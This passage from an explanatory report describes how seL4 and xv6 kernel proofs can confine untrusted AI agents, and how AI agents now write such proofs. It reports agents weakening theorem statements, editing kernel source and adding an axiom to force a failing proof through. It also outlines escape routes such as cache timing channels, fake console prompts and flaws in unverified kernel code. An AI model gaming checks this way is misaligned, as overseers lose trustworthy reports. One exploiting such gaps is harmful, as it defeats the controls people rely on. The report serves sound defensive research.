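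All three routes stay open for anything the specification does not cover. An author can get a requirement wrong, as OSFoundry's agent did in its two failed repairs, and a reviewer running the same model can make the same mistake. A misaligned or steered author could leave the code alone and weaken the statement to be proved. Models already do this without any sign of bad intent. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that they sometimes "silently weaken theorem statements" to make a proof easier. The checker would accept the proof because the weaker statement is true.

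## What do the seL4 proofs guarantee, and what do they assume?

The seL4 proofs are the most thorough that exist for an operating system kernel. The first established functional correctness, which means that the kernel behaves as its specification says. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, a team in Sydney finished this proof on 29 July 2009 by removing the last "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Isabelle. The team later proved that a kernel that meets this specification also enforces integrity and confidentiality. Each result depends on a list of assumptions, and only some of the proofs exist for some kinds of machine.

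### From the specification to the C code

Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the correctness proof compares three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of every kernel call, including its errors, but not how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. The most detailed description is the C code, which the team imports into Isabelle along with a formal account of what C programs mean.

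The team proved that each description refines the one above it, which means that every behaviour of the more detailed description is one that the more abstract description allows. For the C code the condition looks roughly like this:

R(a, c) ∧ (c → c′) ⟹ ∃a′ such that (a → a′) ∧ R(a′, c′)

Here *c* is a state of the C program, *a* is a state in the specification, and R(*a*, *c*) means that *c* represents *a*. If *c* represents *a* and the code can move from *c* to *c′*, the specification must allow a move from *a* to some *a′* that *c′* represents. By induction, if the kernel starts in a state that represents a permitted one, it will also be in such a state after any number of kernel calls.

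Where the specification leaves a choice open, such as which of several waiting programs runs next, the code may make any of the permitted choices, but it may not do anything the specification doesn't allow. If someone added a hidden kernel call that gave every capability to any program that knew a password, the proof would fail because the specification has no such step.

The proof also has to show that the C code never does anything undefined, such as following a null pointer or writing past the end of an array. *The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, lists several classes of bug that this rules out. So no memory error in the verified code can let a program write into the table that holds its capabilities.

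Proofs about other kernels have often not extended to the code. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) describes the security analysis of INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial real-time kernel, as the closest to its own in detail. That analysis proved properties of a model, which people had matched to the source code by hand. If they made a mistake in the matching, the kernel could lack those properties even though the proof was valid.

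### Copying a capability

One kernel call is enough to show what the proof involves. Suppose a program holds a capability to read and write a page of memory, and wants a read-only copy to pass to a helper. It gives the kernel the position of the original, an empty position for the copy, and the rights that the copy should have. The kernel looks up the original, checks that the new position really is empty, and works out the copy's rights:

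rights of the copy = rights of the original ∩ rights requested

A copy of a capability gets only the requested rights that the original also has, so a program that holds a read-only capability and asks for a copy with read and write rights gets a read-only copy. The kernel then stores the copy and uses a tree of capabilities to record which original it came from, so that the owner of the original can later revoke the copies.

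To prove that the C code does this correctly, the team needs facts about the state before the call. For example, the original must refer to an existing object of the right type, and the tree must not contain loops. Such facts, called invariants, hold when the kernel starts, and the team has to prove that every kernel call preserves them.

The tree shows why this takes work. The specification represents it as a function from each capability to its parent. The C code, as Sewell and colleagues describe, uses a linked list, and inserting a copy can change pointers stored next to capabilities that belong to other programs. The proof must show that the list still represents the right tree afterwards. If one pointer were wrong, a later revocation might appear to succeed but miss the copy, and the helper would keep its access.

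Invariants also let programmers leave out some checks. If an invariant guarantees that an object exists, the kernel need not test for it. Someone who reads only a function that omits the test cannot tell whether the omission is a bug, and reviewers of ordinary kernel code have the same difficulty with locks. In seL4, the invariant that justifies the omission is written down, and the proof checker has checked that it holds.

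### Integrity

A functional correctness proof shows that code matches its specification, so any security flaw in the specification will also be in the code. While working on an earlier proof, the seL4 team found a few access-control violations in the specification. They came from rights that made little sense, such as read-only capabilities to threads, and the team removed those rights.

The integrity theorem compares the kernel's behaviour with a policy. The system's designer gives every object a label, usually the name of the component it belongs to. The policy is a set of triples (*x*, *authority*, *y*), each meaning that component *x* has that kind of authority over *y*. Sewell and colleagues use seven kinds: Send and Receive for messages, Read and Write for memory, Grant for passing on capabilities in a message, Reset for interrupting a message channel, and Everything for whatever is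 left.

In slightly simplified notation, the theorem is:

{ agrees(*s*, *p*) ∧ inv(*s*) ∧ running(*s*) = subject(*p*) ∧ *s* = *s₀* } kernel call { integrity(*p*, *s₀*, *s*) }

The conditions on the left must hold before the call. The state *s* must agree with the policy *p*, meaning that no component holds authority the policy does not list. The invariants must hold, and the running thread must belong to the subject, the component whose actions the theorem is about. The condition on the right, integrity(*p*, *s₀*, *s*), holds after the call. It means that every change from the old state *s₀* to the new state *s* is one the policy allows the subject to make.

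Eight rules define which changes to kernel objects are acceptable. An object may stay unchanged, or it may change in any way if it belongs to the subject. A thread in another component may receive a message if it was waiting on a channel to which the subject has Send authority, but only the thread's registers and running state may then change. The remaining object rules cover receiving, waiting queues and related cases. Similar rules cover memory, including the buffers for longer messages.

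The theorem also applies to sequences of calls, because the integrity relation is transitive. If the changes from *s₀* to *s₁* and from *s₁* to *s₂* are acceptable, so are the changes from *s₀* to *s₂*. Between calls, the hardware limits a program to the memory pages the kernel has mapped for it, and those mappings count as authority in the theorem.

The theorem doesn't restrict what the subject's code does, so the subject could be a program written by an attacker or an agent misled by prompt injection. It can make any kernel calls in any order and still change only objects it had authority to change. Sending a false invoice over a permitted channel counts as a permitted change.

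The same results also imply much of availability, the property that nobody can take away a component's resources without permission. seL4 has no memory pool of its own that programs could exhaust. Heiser explains that a program must supply memory from its own share for each object it has the kernel create, so it cannot use up other programs' memory by creating thousands of objects.

### Authority confinement

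A limit based on a policy is useful only if the policy remains accurate as programs copy capabilities and pass them around. Sewell and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, authority confinement. Under the same conditions, if the kernel's state agrees with the policy before a call, it still does afterwards. The running component can move authority around only within the policy's limits.

Authority here includes more than the capabilities a component holds. A thread that has started to send a message may finish without a second check, because checking again would take time. The team therefore counts a thread that is waiting to send as having authority, separate from its capabilities.

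Authority confinement holds only for policies that meet certain conditions. A component that may grant capabilities to another can break the policy in one call if the policy forbids the other from having them. The theorem therefore requires that the subject does not have Everything authority over any other component, and that components connected by Grant share a label, so the proof treats them as one. The subject must also have full authority over itself and be allowed to send the messages that hardware interrupts trigger, because an interrupt can arrive while it is running.

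Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks. Its router is a complete, untrusted copy of Linux. Each time the device switches networks, a small manager deletes the router and starts a fresh one, so no router ever connects to both. The router meets the theorems' conditions, and the theorems therefore limit what its millions of lines of code can do. The manager does not meet them because it can reach every network. Its code needs a separate proof, as does the code of an orchestrator that hands capabilities to agents.

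The theorems also assume that the system's initial state agrees with the policy. For some machines, the team has verified a program that reads a description of which components should hold which capabilities and sets up the system accordingly. Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of the verification, has started the same work for 64-bit Arm.

This line of proof goes back to EROS, an earlier capability-based operating system. In *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000), Jonathan Shapiro and Samuel Weber addressed Lampson's confinement problem. In EROS, a trusted service called a constructor creates a program and inspects its initial capabilities. The constructor certifies the program as confined if the customer has approved every capability that would let it send information out. Shapiro and Weber proved that this initial inspection is enough, because no sequence of operations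 can produce an outgoing channel that the initial capabilities did not already allow.

Authority confinement in seL4 has the same form, in that a limit holds at the start and every operation preserves it. But Shapiro and Weber's proof was about a mathematical model of EROS that was simpler than seL4's and had no formal connection to the code. The seL4 team had also proved a similar limit for a simplified model of its own kernel. When the team tried to connect seL4 directly to take-grant, a classic model of how authority spreads, it got stuck twice. A single seL4 call combines several take-grant steps, and a capability that one step depends on may have moved or disappeared before that step is reached. The team avoided the problem by comparing each state with a fixed policy.

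### Confidentiality

Integrity limits what a component can change, but a component can also do harm by reading. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proved confidentiality for all 8,830 lines of C in the kernel at the time.

The theorem compares two runs of the machine. Write *s* ~d *t* if domain *d*, a group of programs, sees no difference between the states *s* and *t*. Let *r* be the domain that is running, and let *s′* and *t′* be the states after one more step. In simplified form:

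*s* ~d *t*, and *s* ~scheduler *t*, and (if *r* may inform *d*, then *s* ~r *t*) ⟹ *s′* ~d *t′*

Suppose the two runs differ only in a bank password that the payments agent holds, and the policy does not let information flow from the payments agent's domain to the email agent's domain, directly or through other domains. The email agent then sees the same thing in both runs after every step, so it cannot work out the password from any combination of its observations. This guarantee is stronger than showing that the email agent cannot read the page where the password is stored.

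Confidentiality does not carry over from a specification to code as easily as integrity does. If a specification lets the kernel run either of two waiting programs next, code that chooses between them according to a secret bit implements the specification correctly but reveals the bit. Before proving confidentiality, the team had to remove such open choices from the specification wherever a program could observe the result.

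The guarantee holds between the domains of seL4's scheduler, which take turns on the processor according to a fixed schedule, and not between arbitrary threads. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists this as a requirement on system setup. Integrity can hold between two agents in the same domain, but the theorem does not rule out one learning about the other. An organisation that wants to keep the agents' data apart has to give each agent its own domain.

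Proofcraft announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, the architecture of most phones and many cloud servers, on 21 August 2026. In March, Heiser had expected it by the middle of the year. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, explains that the contents of virtual processors and floating-point units can stay in physical registers when the machine switches programs. Earlier proofs had not dealt with such objects, and covering them required new techniques.

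### The cost of the proofs

The original proof of functional correctness covered about 8,500 lines of C and ran to about 200,000 lines, or roughly 24 lines of proof for each line of code. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years, while Klein and colleagues put it at about 20, over four years. The higher figure includes tools and libraries that a similar project could reuse, such as the framework for reasoning about C.

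Klein and colleagues estimate that this was cheaper than certifying a kernel to the highest traditional standard, but about five times as expensive as good ordinary engineering. The later security proofs took much less effort than the first proof because they mostly concern the specification, which is simpler than the code. Proving integrity and authority confinement took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines of proof. The full set of proofs has since grown to more than a million lines as seL4 gained new features and support for new kinds of processor.

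Heiser's estimate that effort grows with the square of the specification's size rests on three measurements that Klein and colleagues on the seL4 team combined. The length of the C code for each kernel call was proportional to the length of its specification. The effort for a proof was proportional to the proof's length, which grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved, measured by the number of definitions involved. Together these suggest that a specification twice as large needs four times the effort.

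The relationship is rougher than that suggests. The three measurements did not use exactly the same pieces of work, and the last fits well only after the researchers leave out definitions that a proof never uses. Others examined about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs and found that the square law fitted about 50, mainly in software verification. The law is plausible for a kernel because each new feature has to preserve the invariants that all the others rely on.

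If the square law holds, a system ten times the size of seL4 would take 1,100 person-years to verify at the original rate, or 110 if it were split into ten parts that could be verified separately. Heiser warns that the lower figure is optimistic because the parts need specifications for their interfaces. He also says seL4 itself doesn't divide well because its functions depend so heavily on one another. Both figures are for human labour and could fall a great deal if AI agents write the proofs.

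### What the proofs leave out

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions, and its *Verified Configurations* lists the properties proved for each kind of machine. The following summary, current as of late 2026, draws on both documents and later announcements.

| Part of the system | What the proofs cover | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | Nothing: about 340 lines on Arm, and a similar amount elsewhere, have to be correct | People review it by hand |
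| Boot code | Nothing: about 1,200 lines have to leave the kernel in a correct state | People review it by hand; the team once proved an earlier version |
| Processor, caches and address translation | Only the kernel's use of them, on the assumption that they work as modelled | Researchers are working on a fuller model |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Nothing: they have to be absent or behave well | No verified configuration includes the hardware that restrains them |
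| Timing channels | Nothing | Defences exist; their verification is in progress |
| Several processor cores | One core only | Verification of a multicore version is in progress |
| Mixed-criticality version | Functional correctness on 64-bit RISC-V | Finished in June 2026; Proofcraft is working on 64-bit Arm |
| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality | Proofcraft finished confidentiality in August 2026 |
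| 64-bit x86 | Functional correctness, except for a fast route for common messages | The Foundation lists no security proofs |

The last row matters for confining agents on ordinary servers, many of which use x86 processors. On x86, the C code matches its specification, but nobody has extended the integrity and confidentiality theorems to that platform. The proofs also apply only to particular build settings, so an organisation that turns on an unverified option does not get the full guarantee.

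On every architecture, a device such as a network card can write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty driver could make it overwrite the kernel. Hardware called an IOMMU can restrict where a device writes, but no verified configuration of seL4 yet includes the code that manages it. Until one does, the TCB includes the driver of any device that can write to memory directly.

Timing channels are the modern form of Lampson's trick of varying the load on a machine. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) shows how one works through a cache, the small fast memory that programs share. One program fills part of the cache with its own data and lets a second program run. If the first program's next access to that data is slow, the second must have pushed the data out, which reveals what part of memory the second program used. Two agents forbidden to communicate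 could signal to each other this way. The defence, called time protection, divides the shared caches between programs, clears the other caches at every switch between programs, and makes each switch take a fixed amount of time. Researchers have built and tested it for seL4 but have not finished proving that it works.

The mixed-criticality version can limit how much processor time each program uses, which would keep a runaway agent from slowing down everything else. In March 2026 Heiser expected its verification to finish in 2027. The RISC-V proof that Proofcraft announced in June covers functional correctness, so 2027 still looks reasonable for the remaining work.

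The kernel uses the processor's address translation to separate programs, and the proof covers that use. Address translation also affects how the kernel reaches its own memory. The team worked out by hand which conditions would keep this access safe, and proved that the kernel meets them. The proof assumes that this list of conditions is complete, which Isabelle cannot check.

### Where faults have turned up

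According to the Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof was finished. It also reports defects in every class of unverified code, even in verified configurations. The Foundation promotes seL4, but it publishes the defects in detail, and they are where one would expect, given what the proofs cover.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, describes three serious ones:

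- On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough authority over memory could crash the whole kernel by asking it to clean the cache for a page that was no longer mapped. The fault affected every previous version, including verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache operations are correct.
- On Arm machines running virtual machines, the kernel did not save and restore one register properly when it switched threads, so one guest system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. This also affected verified configurations, because switching threads is another assumption.
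- On 64-bit x86, a malicious guest and the program that manages its virtual machine could together run their own code with full kernel privilege. This affected only unverified configurations.

The register fault is a small breach of integrity in a kernel with an integrity proof. The theorem still holds because it assumes correct thread switching, but it would not have protected a user of the machine from this fault. More such faults probably remain. For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the code outside the proofs and fixed further issues, and they thanked Anthropic for reporting several of them. An agent trying to escape from seL4 would also do best to search the code outside the proofs.

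The same release notes also show that engineers found some of the problems fixed in July while verifying the mixed-criticality version, which people had already been using without a proof.

There is also some evidence from deliberate attacks. In a US defence research programme, professional attackers tried to take over an unmanned helicopter whose mission computer ran seL4. Klein and colleagues report that the attackers, who had succeeded against earlier versions of the programme's vehicles, could not break out of a Linux virtual machine on board even when they started with full control of it. Failed attacks prove little on their own, as Anderson pointed out, but these at least tested the hardware and settings that the proofs assume.

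### Why the author of the C code doesn't matter

None of the conditions in these theorems concerns who wrote the code. The refinement proof covers every possible behavior of the C code as written. If an agent rewrites the function that copies capabilities, and the proof checker accepts a proof that the new version meets the unchanged specification, the integrity and authority confinement theorems still apply. Where the team has also verified the compiled program, the guarantee applies to the machine code that runs, so the C code is only an intermediate step.

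However, the guarantee covers only one version of the code. A change may break the proof, and somebody then has to repair it before the theorems apply again. Until then, the organisation relies on the change's author and reviewers, as it would with Linux.

Who wrote the code also still matters wherever the proofs don't apply. The proofs assume that the assembly and boot code are correct, so if an agent edits either and introduces a flaw, the guarantees that depend on that code could fail. Even in verified C, a malicious author could write a function that always gives the right answer but takes slightly longer when a certain secret bit is one. The specification doesn't limit how long the function takes, so the proof would still succeed, and a program that measures the delay could read the secret. For such changes, an organisation needs the precautions it would take with unverified code.

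## Can AI agents write and maintain the proofs?

AI agents can now write nearly all of a machine-checked proof about a small operating system kernel, although people still design the main parts of the argument. This matters for confinement because a proof applies to only one version of the code. If agents change a kernel faster than anyone can repair its proofs, the organisation using it has to either keep running an older version that has a proof or switch to unproven code.

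### Why an untrusted author can supply a proof

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical. Similarly, factoring the product of two large primes is hard, but if someone offers you two candidates, you can check them by multiplying, no matter where they came from.

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula used this difference to build a security mechanism called proof-carrying code. It lets the owner of a computer safely run a program, such as an extension that runs inside the kernel, without trusting its author. The owner publishes a safety policy, which might allow the program to write only to certain parts of memory. The author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's machine works out from the program it received what must be true for the program to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes this. If somebody alters the program or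 the proof on the way, either the check fails or the program still obeys the policy.

An AI agent can write the proofs even if it is untrusted. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because their invented steps do no harm. The checker rejects an invalid proof, even from a misaligned agent, and the agent has to try again. If the agent fails to find a proof, the organisation keeps its current version of the software.

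An agent that can't prove a theorem may still be able to change the theorem, change the code, or add an axiom (a statement that the checker accepts without proof), and agents have tried all three.

### How a model searches for a proof

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, illustrate the search with a theorem about an seL4 kernel operation that swaps the contents of two capability slots. The theorem is that if the kernel's objects contain no dangling pointers (references to something that no longer exists) before the swap, they contain none afterwards. The human-written proof has three steps. The first replaces the operation's name with its definition. The second works backwards through the definition, using theorems that the seL4 team had already proved about the smaller operations inside it, until nothing is left to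 prove. The third closes the proof.

The program by He and colleagues finds such proofs by trial and error. It gives a language model the current proof state (the known facts and the goals still to be proved), and the model suggests several next steps. Isabelle tries each one and returns either a new proof state or an error.

If the model suggests working backwards with a theorem that doesn't exist, Isabelle rejects the step and the program tries existing theorems with a similar role. If the model picks useful theorems but the wrong way of applying them, the program tries other common ways. It then discards any new proof state in which it finds a counterexample, because a counterexample shows that the goal is false and can't be proved. It continues with the remaining state that ranks best by the model's scores. If the search gets stuck, an older automatic prover called Sledgehammer tries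 to finish the proof.

The program proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4, using small models trained on existing seL4 proofs. An earlier system had proved 88 of the benchmark's 1,077 test theorems, or 8%. When experts worked with the program, their proof-writing effort fell by 71.1% on average.

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoReal, a system from Zhejiang University that uses a seven-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an organisation's own machines. The team trained the model on about 200,000 seL4 proof steps, each with an explanation. Given a theorem with the relevant definitions and earlier results, the model writes the whole proof in one go, without feedback from Isabelle. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from all ten parts of the seL4 proofs. The previous best published figure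 was 27.06%, by GPT-4, but on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two percentages don't show exactly how much better AutoReal is.

Both teams measured how well a model can re-prove a theorem that people have already proved. People had also stated each theorem correctly and supplied the supporting results, which is much of the work in a new project. The Zhejiang team kept its test theorems out of its own training data, but the seL4 proofs are public, so both teams' underlying models may have been trained on some of them before the teams did their own training.

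However, results from these small models are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. He and colleagues also gave the capability-swap theorem to two leading models of late 2025, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both failed, even after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle, partly because they relied on theorems that don't exist. Later in 2026, agents running newer models did far more.

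### A kernel proved down to its machine code

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how two researchers at MIT used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, the teaching operating system that OSFoundry's agents rebuilt. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days, including building a new verification framework called MachCSL.

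The main theorem is about the 8,725 machine instructions in the compiled kernel, so neither the C code nor the compiler has to be trusted. The proof uses a detailed model of a RISC-V processor from RISC-V International, which maintains the standard. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, a disk, serial ports and interrupts. Under the theorem, if a machine with eight processor cores starts with these instructions in memory, the kernel's invariants hold at every moment, regardless of the order in which the cores and devices act or when the power fails. The theorem therefore covers the boot code, the assembly code and multicore execution, all gaps in the seL4 proofs.

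With eight cores, a proof cannot go through every possible order of events one by one. MachCSL handles this with concurrent separation logic, which keeps track of who owns each piece of memory. A proof about a function may use a memory location only if the function owns it, and two functions can never own the same location at once. Locks transfer ownership. In simplified notation, a lock at address *l* that protects some data *P* satisfies this invariant:

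lock(*l*, *P*) = ∃*v* such that *l* ↦ *v* ∗ ((*v* = 0 ∗ *P*) ∨ *v* = 1)

Here *l* ↦ *v* means that address *l* holds the value *v*, and the star joins facts about separate pieces of memory. When the value is 0, the lock is free and owns the data. When a core takes the lock, the value becomes 1 and ownership of the data passes to the code running on that core. The proof can then assume that nothing else on the machine can touch the data. The code must give ownership back to release the lock.

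This deals with the kind of mistake that spoiled OSFoundry's repair of the Linux network table, where the chosen locks did not protect the data. In xv6, for example, one function changed the record of a process's parent while holding the wrong lock. The proof of that function could not be completed because the function never owned the record.

### What the proof establishes about isolation

A kernel that confines programs has to stay safe whatever instructions they contain. Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove this by induction. Their invariant for a processor running a user program includes the conditions that the processor is in unprivileged mode, that the program can reach only the memory the kernel has mapped for it, and that any error or system call leads to the kernel's own entry point. They then show, for each instruction the processor could execute, that afterward either the invariant still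 holds or the processor has entered the kernel at that entry point.

It follows that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory or enter the kernel by another route. These properties are close to the first two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, that nobody can tamper with it or bypass it. The proof attempt also showed that the researchers had wrongly assumed a core stays awake while it runs a user program. RISC-V has an instruction that lets the program put the core to sleep. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt gives control back to the kernel.

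The researchers also added a simple sandbox, modelled on a Linux feature called seccomp. A program inside it cannot open, create or delete files or kill other processes, nor can any program it starts. The proof shows that even an unverified program in the sandbox cannot change the file system, except through files that were already open when it started. An orchestrator that launched an agent this way would first have to close every file the agent should not write to. The sandboxed program also keeps its access to the console, so it could keep printing after the user thinks it has finished, for instance to show a fake prompt and read what the user types. The theorem therefore allows any console output from then until the machine restarts.

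The proof does not cover non-interference, the property that one process cannot leak data to another or observe what another does. xv6 thus has no equivalent of seL4's confidentiality theorem, and two agents on it might be able to exchange secrets. The proof also does not cover liveness, the property that something eventually happens, such as every process getting a turn. A kernel that froze at start-up would therefore satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled out such a freeze by running xv6 and checking that it produces output.

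The result also depends on the model of the machine. For example, the model assumes that other cores see a core's writes in the order it made them, but the RISC-V standard also allows processors that don't guarantee this order. The researchers tested the model by running short programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and checking that the model allowed every result they saw.

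### What the people did

The finished development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Agents wrote about 1.27 million, and other tools generated the rest. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not need to read the proofs, but they planned the whole approach and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers and specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

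The researchers found the agents good at proving a clearly stated specification and bad at finding the right abstractions. In the file system, for example, the agents described what every function did in terms of the bytes on the disk. The specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. After the researchers made them introduce the ideas of a file record, a directory and a directory tree, the agents completed the work. The agents also needed help deciding which lock or function should own which shared data.

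Given a vague goal, an agent could spend days adding theorems and cases without getting any closer to it. The researchers would then throw the work away and start a new agent with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each, including the proof about arbitrary user programs. The researchers came to understand the problem better from these failures and worked out for themselves what to change.

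Agents could do some of this for each other. One agent spent about two days failing to redesign the proof for the kernel's cache of disk blocks. Two other agents then reviewed its design, and the three passed the document back and forth about ten times in a few hours, finding new problems each time. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours. If all three agents miss a design flaw, the checker will usually reject the resulting proof, so shared blind spots matter less in this kind of review.

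*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier post from the verification company Galois, reported that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert in a similar role, as a "project manager". Agents have since needed less supervision in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote a 13-million-line proof in Lean. But mathematicians stated that theorem centuries ago and have known a proof since the 1990s. For a kernel, somebody has to decide what to prove, and there is no textbook proof to follow.

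### What the agents did when a proof would not go through

In the most useful episode for an organisation that doesn't trust its agents, an agent could not prove the correctness of ialloc, a function that finds a free record on the disk for a new file. On one attempt the agent changed the kernel's source code so that the proof would succeed, and on another it added an axiom.

The researchers noticed the changed source because the agent had no permission to write to the official xv6 repository. They noticed the axiom because an automatic report lists every axiom the main theorem depends on. Nobody could have proved the function correct, because a bug in another function allowed two processes to use the same record at once.

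Nothing suggests the agent meant any harm. But the proof checker alone would not have stopped it, because a proof about different code, or one that uses an extra axiom, can still be valid. An organisation therefore has to keep the code to be verified, the theorem and the list of permitted axioms where the agent cannot change them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had trouble early on with agents that changed a function's specification to make its proof easier. Putting specifications and proofs in separate files made it clearer to the agents what they were allowed to edit.

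A theorem can also be worthless even if no one has tampered with it. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished. The agent replied that the theorem about surviving a crash was empty because it assumed the machine restarted with a new disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

People have to read far fewer than 1.6 million lines to check what the researchers proved. The theorem about what users see on the console depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines for the processor model. People don't need to check most specifications inside the proof as carefully, because the main theorem can't be proved if two of them conflict.

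### Bugs that the proofs exposed

The project found 13 bugs. Ten were in the xv6 kernel and one was in its text-search program, grep. The other two were in the tools, one in the RISC-V model and one in the software that translates the model into Lean. Universities have taught with xv6 for many years, so plenty of people had already read the code.

At least one of the kernel bugs affected the separation between programs. A processor core keeps recently used instructions in a cache, and xv6 did not clear this cache when it loaded a new program. The core could then execute instructions left over from an earlier program that had used the same memory. Another bug appeared only when the researchers put two proofs together. The kernel used one procedure to write its own messages to the serial port and another to write users' output. Agents had proved each procedure correct separately, but the combined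 proof failed because both procedures claimed ownership of the same device.

The error in the RISC-V model concerned page tables, which record the memory a program may access. In the model, one core could accidentally restore an entry that another core had just deleted, giving a program access to memory that the kernel had taken back. The model's maintainers confirmed the error.

The researchers found this error because the model allowed something dangerous, which made a true theorem about the kernel impossible to prove. The opposite error, where the model leaves out something dangerous that real processors do, is harder to notice because the proof succeeds even though the kernel is unsafe. Only careful reading or tests against real hardware can find such errors.

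### Proofs about existing libraries

Agents have also started to prove properties of ordinary software that organisations already use. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by a team from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Zeldovich co-wrote it, so this study and the xv6 project are not entirely independent.

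The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. Each fuzz test has an entry point that passes the input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these entry points that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes, while fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

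Libraries like these can be part of a TCB. A network proxy, for example, has to interpret whatever an agent sends it, and a memory error in that code could let the agent take over the proxy. A no-crash proof would rule out such errors for the entry points it covers. It would not show that the proxy blocks the right requests, because a proxy could forward every request without crashing.

The proofs also describe a modelled RISC-V machine running Linux with musl, a small implementation of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with a different C library, glibc. The compiled code is different on those machines, so the proofs do not apply to it directly.

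*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards closing this gap. Two security companies used leading AI models with expert guidance to prove in Lean how one complete x86 program with glibc behaves, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. This was hard even for a simple program. Before the program's own code begins, glibc typically runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl does on RISC-V. One string-comparison routine takes 316 instructions in the x86 version the team had to verify, compared with 14 in musl's. The model covers only single-threaded programs, and the theorem assumes one specific processor and a kernel that never refuses requests for memory. The theorem also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up. The companies began the work in mid-September 2026, only about six weeks before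 publishing.

### The size and cost of the proofs

Proofs by agents are much longer than proofs by people, but take far less human time.

| Project | What the proof is about | Length of the proof | Ratio | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, functional correctness | About 8,500 lines of C | About 200,000 lines | About 24 lines per line of code | People, in 11 to 20 person-years |
| xv6 with MachCSL | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, as compiled | About 1.27 million lines by agents, plus 330,000 that tools generated | About 190 agent-written lines per line of code | Claude agents, with two researchers, in 102 days |
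| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points in 123 compiled libraries | About 180 million lines | About 750,000 lines per entry point | Claude, in a joint project by two companies |

The ratio for xv6 is a little high because the proof also covers several user programs that the 6,657 lines leave out. Counting only the kernel-specific parts, the ratio is about 109. Much of the remaining difference comes from verifying machine code, since the proof has to cover every instruction. The agents also spelled out steps that a person would have left to Rocq's automatic search, because detailed proofs are faster to check. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich later had an agent translate everything into Lean, the result was about half as long and took about a fifth of the time to check.

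Even if both researchers had worked on xv6 on all 102 days, the project would have taken less than one person-year, compared with 11 to 20 for seL4. AI explains only part of this difference. The seL4 team had to build many of its tools, while the xv6 project could start from an existing processor model and an established logic for concurrent programs. The kernels and the properties proved about them also differ. Still, Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that work this tedious would have been prohibitive by hand, so without agents they would probably have proved something less detailed.

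A longer proof takes more time to check, but it is no less trustworthy, because a program checks it. The complete Rocq version takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, including 17 minutes to list the axioms behind the main theorem.

### When an agent changes the code

Once a kernel has a proof, each change to the code affects the proof in one of three ways:

- The change leaves the argument intact but moves things around. A proof about machine code is very sensitive to this, because a small edit to one function can shift addresses throughout the kernel.
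- The change alters how a function works but not what it promises to the rest of the kernel. Somebody then has to prove the function again, while the arguments about the functions that call it still hold.
- The change alters a promise or an invariant, and every proof that relied on the old one may need work.

Agents handle the first kind well. Each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6 and recompiled it, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. The researchers also had agents write scripts to update addresses, so that later repairs would take less work. They doubt that human engineers would have been willing to repair the proofs after every recompilation.

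Changes to promises and invariants are much slower. When the researchers were strengthening the specifications of system calls, they found problems one at a time, and each round of revision took about an hour. They also found it much easier to get agents to write new specifications and proofs than to revise existing ones. Without close supervision, an agent asked to reorganise a proof might go back to the old design or rebuild something that already existed. This is a concern for maintenance, which is mostly revision of existing work.

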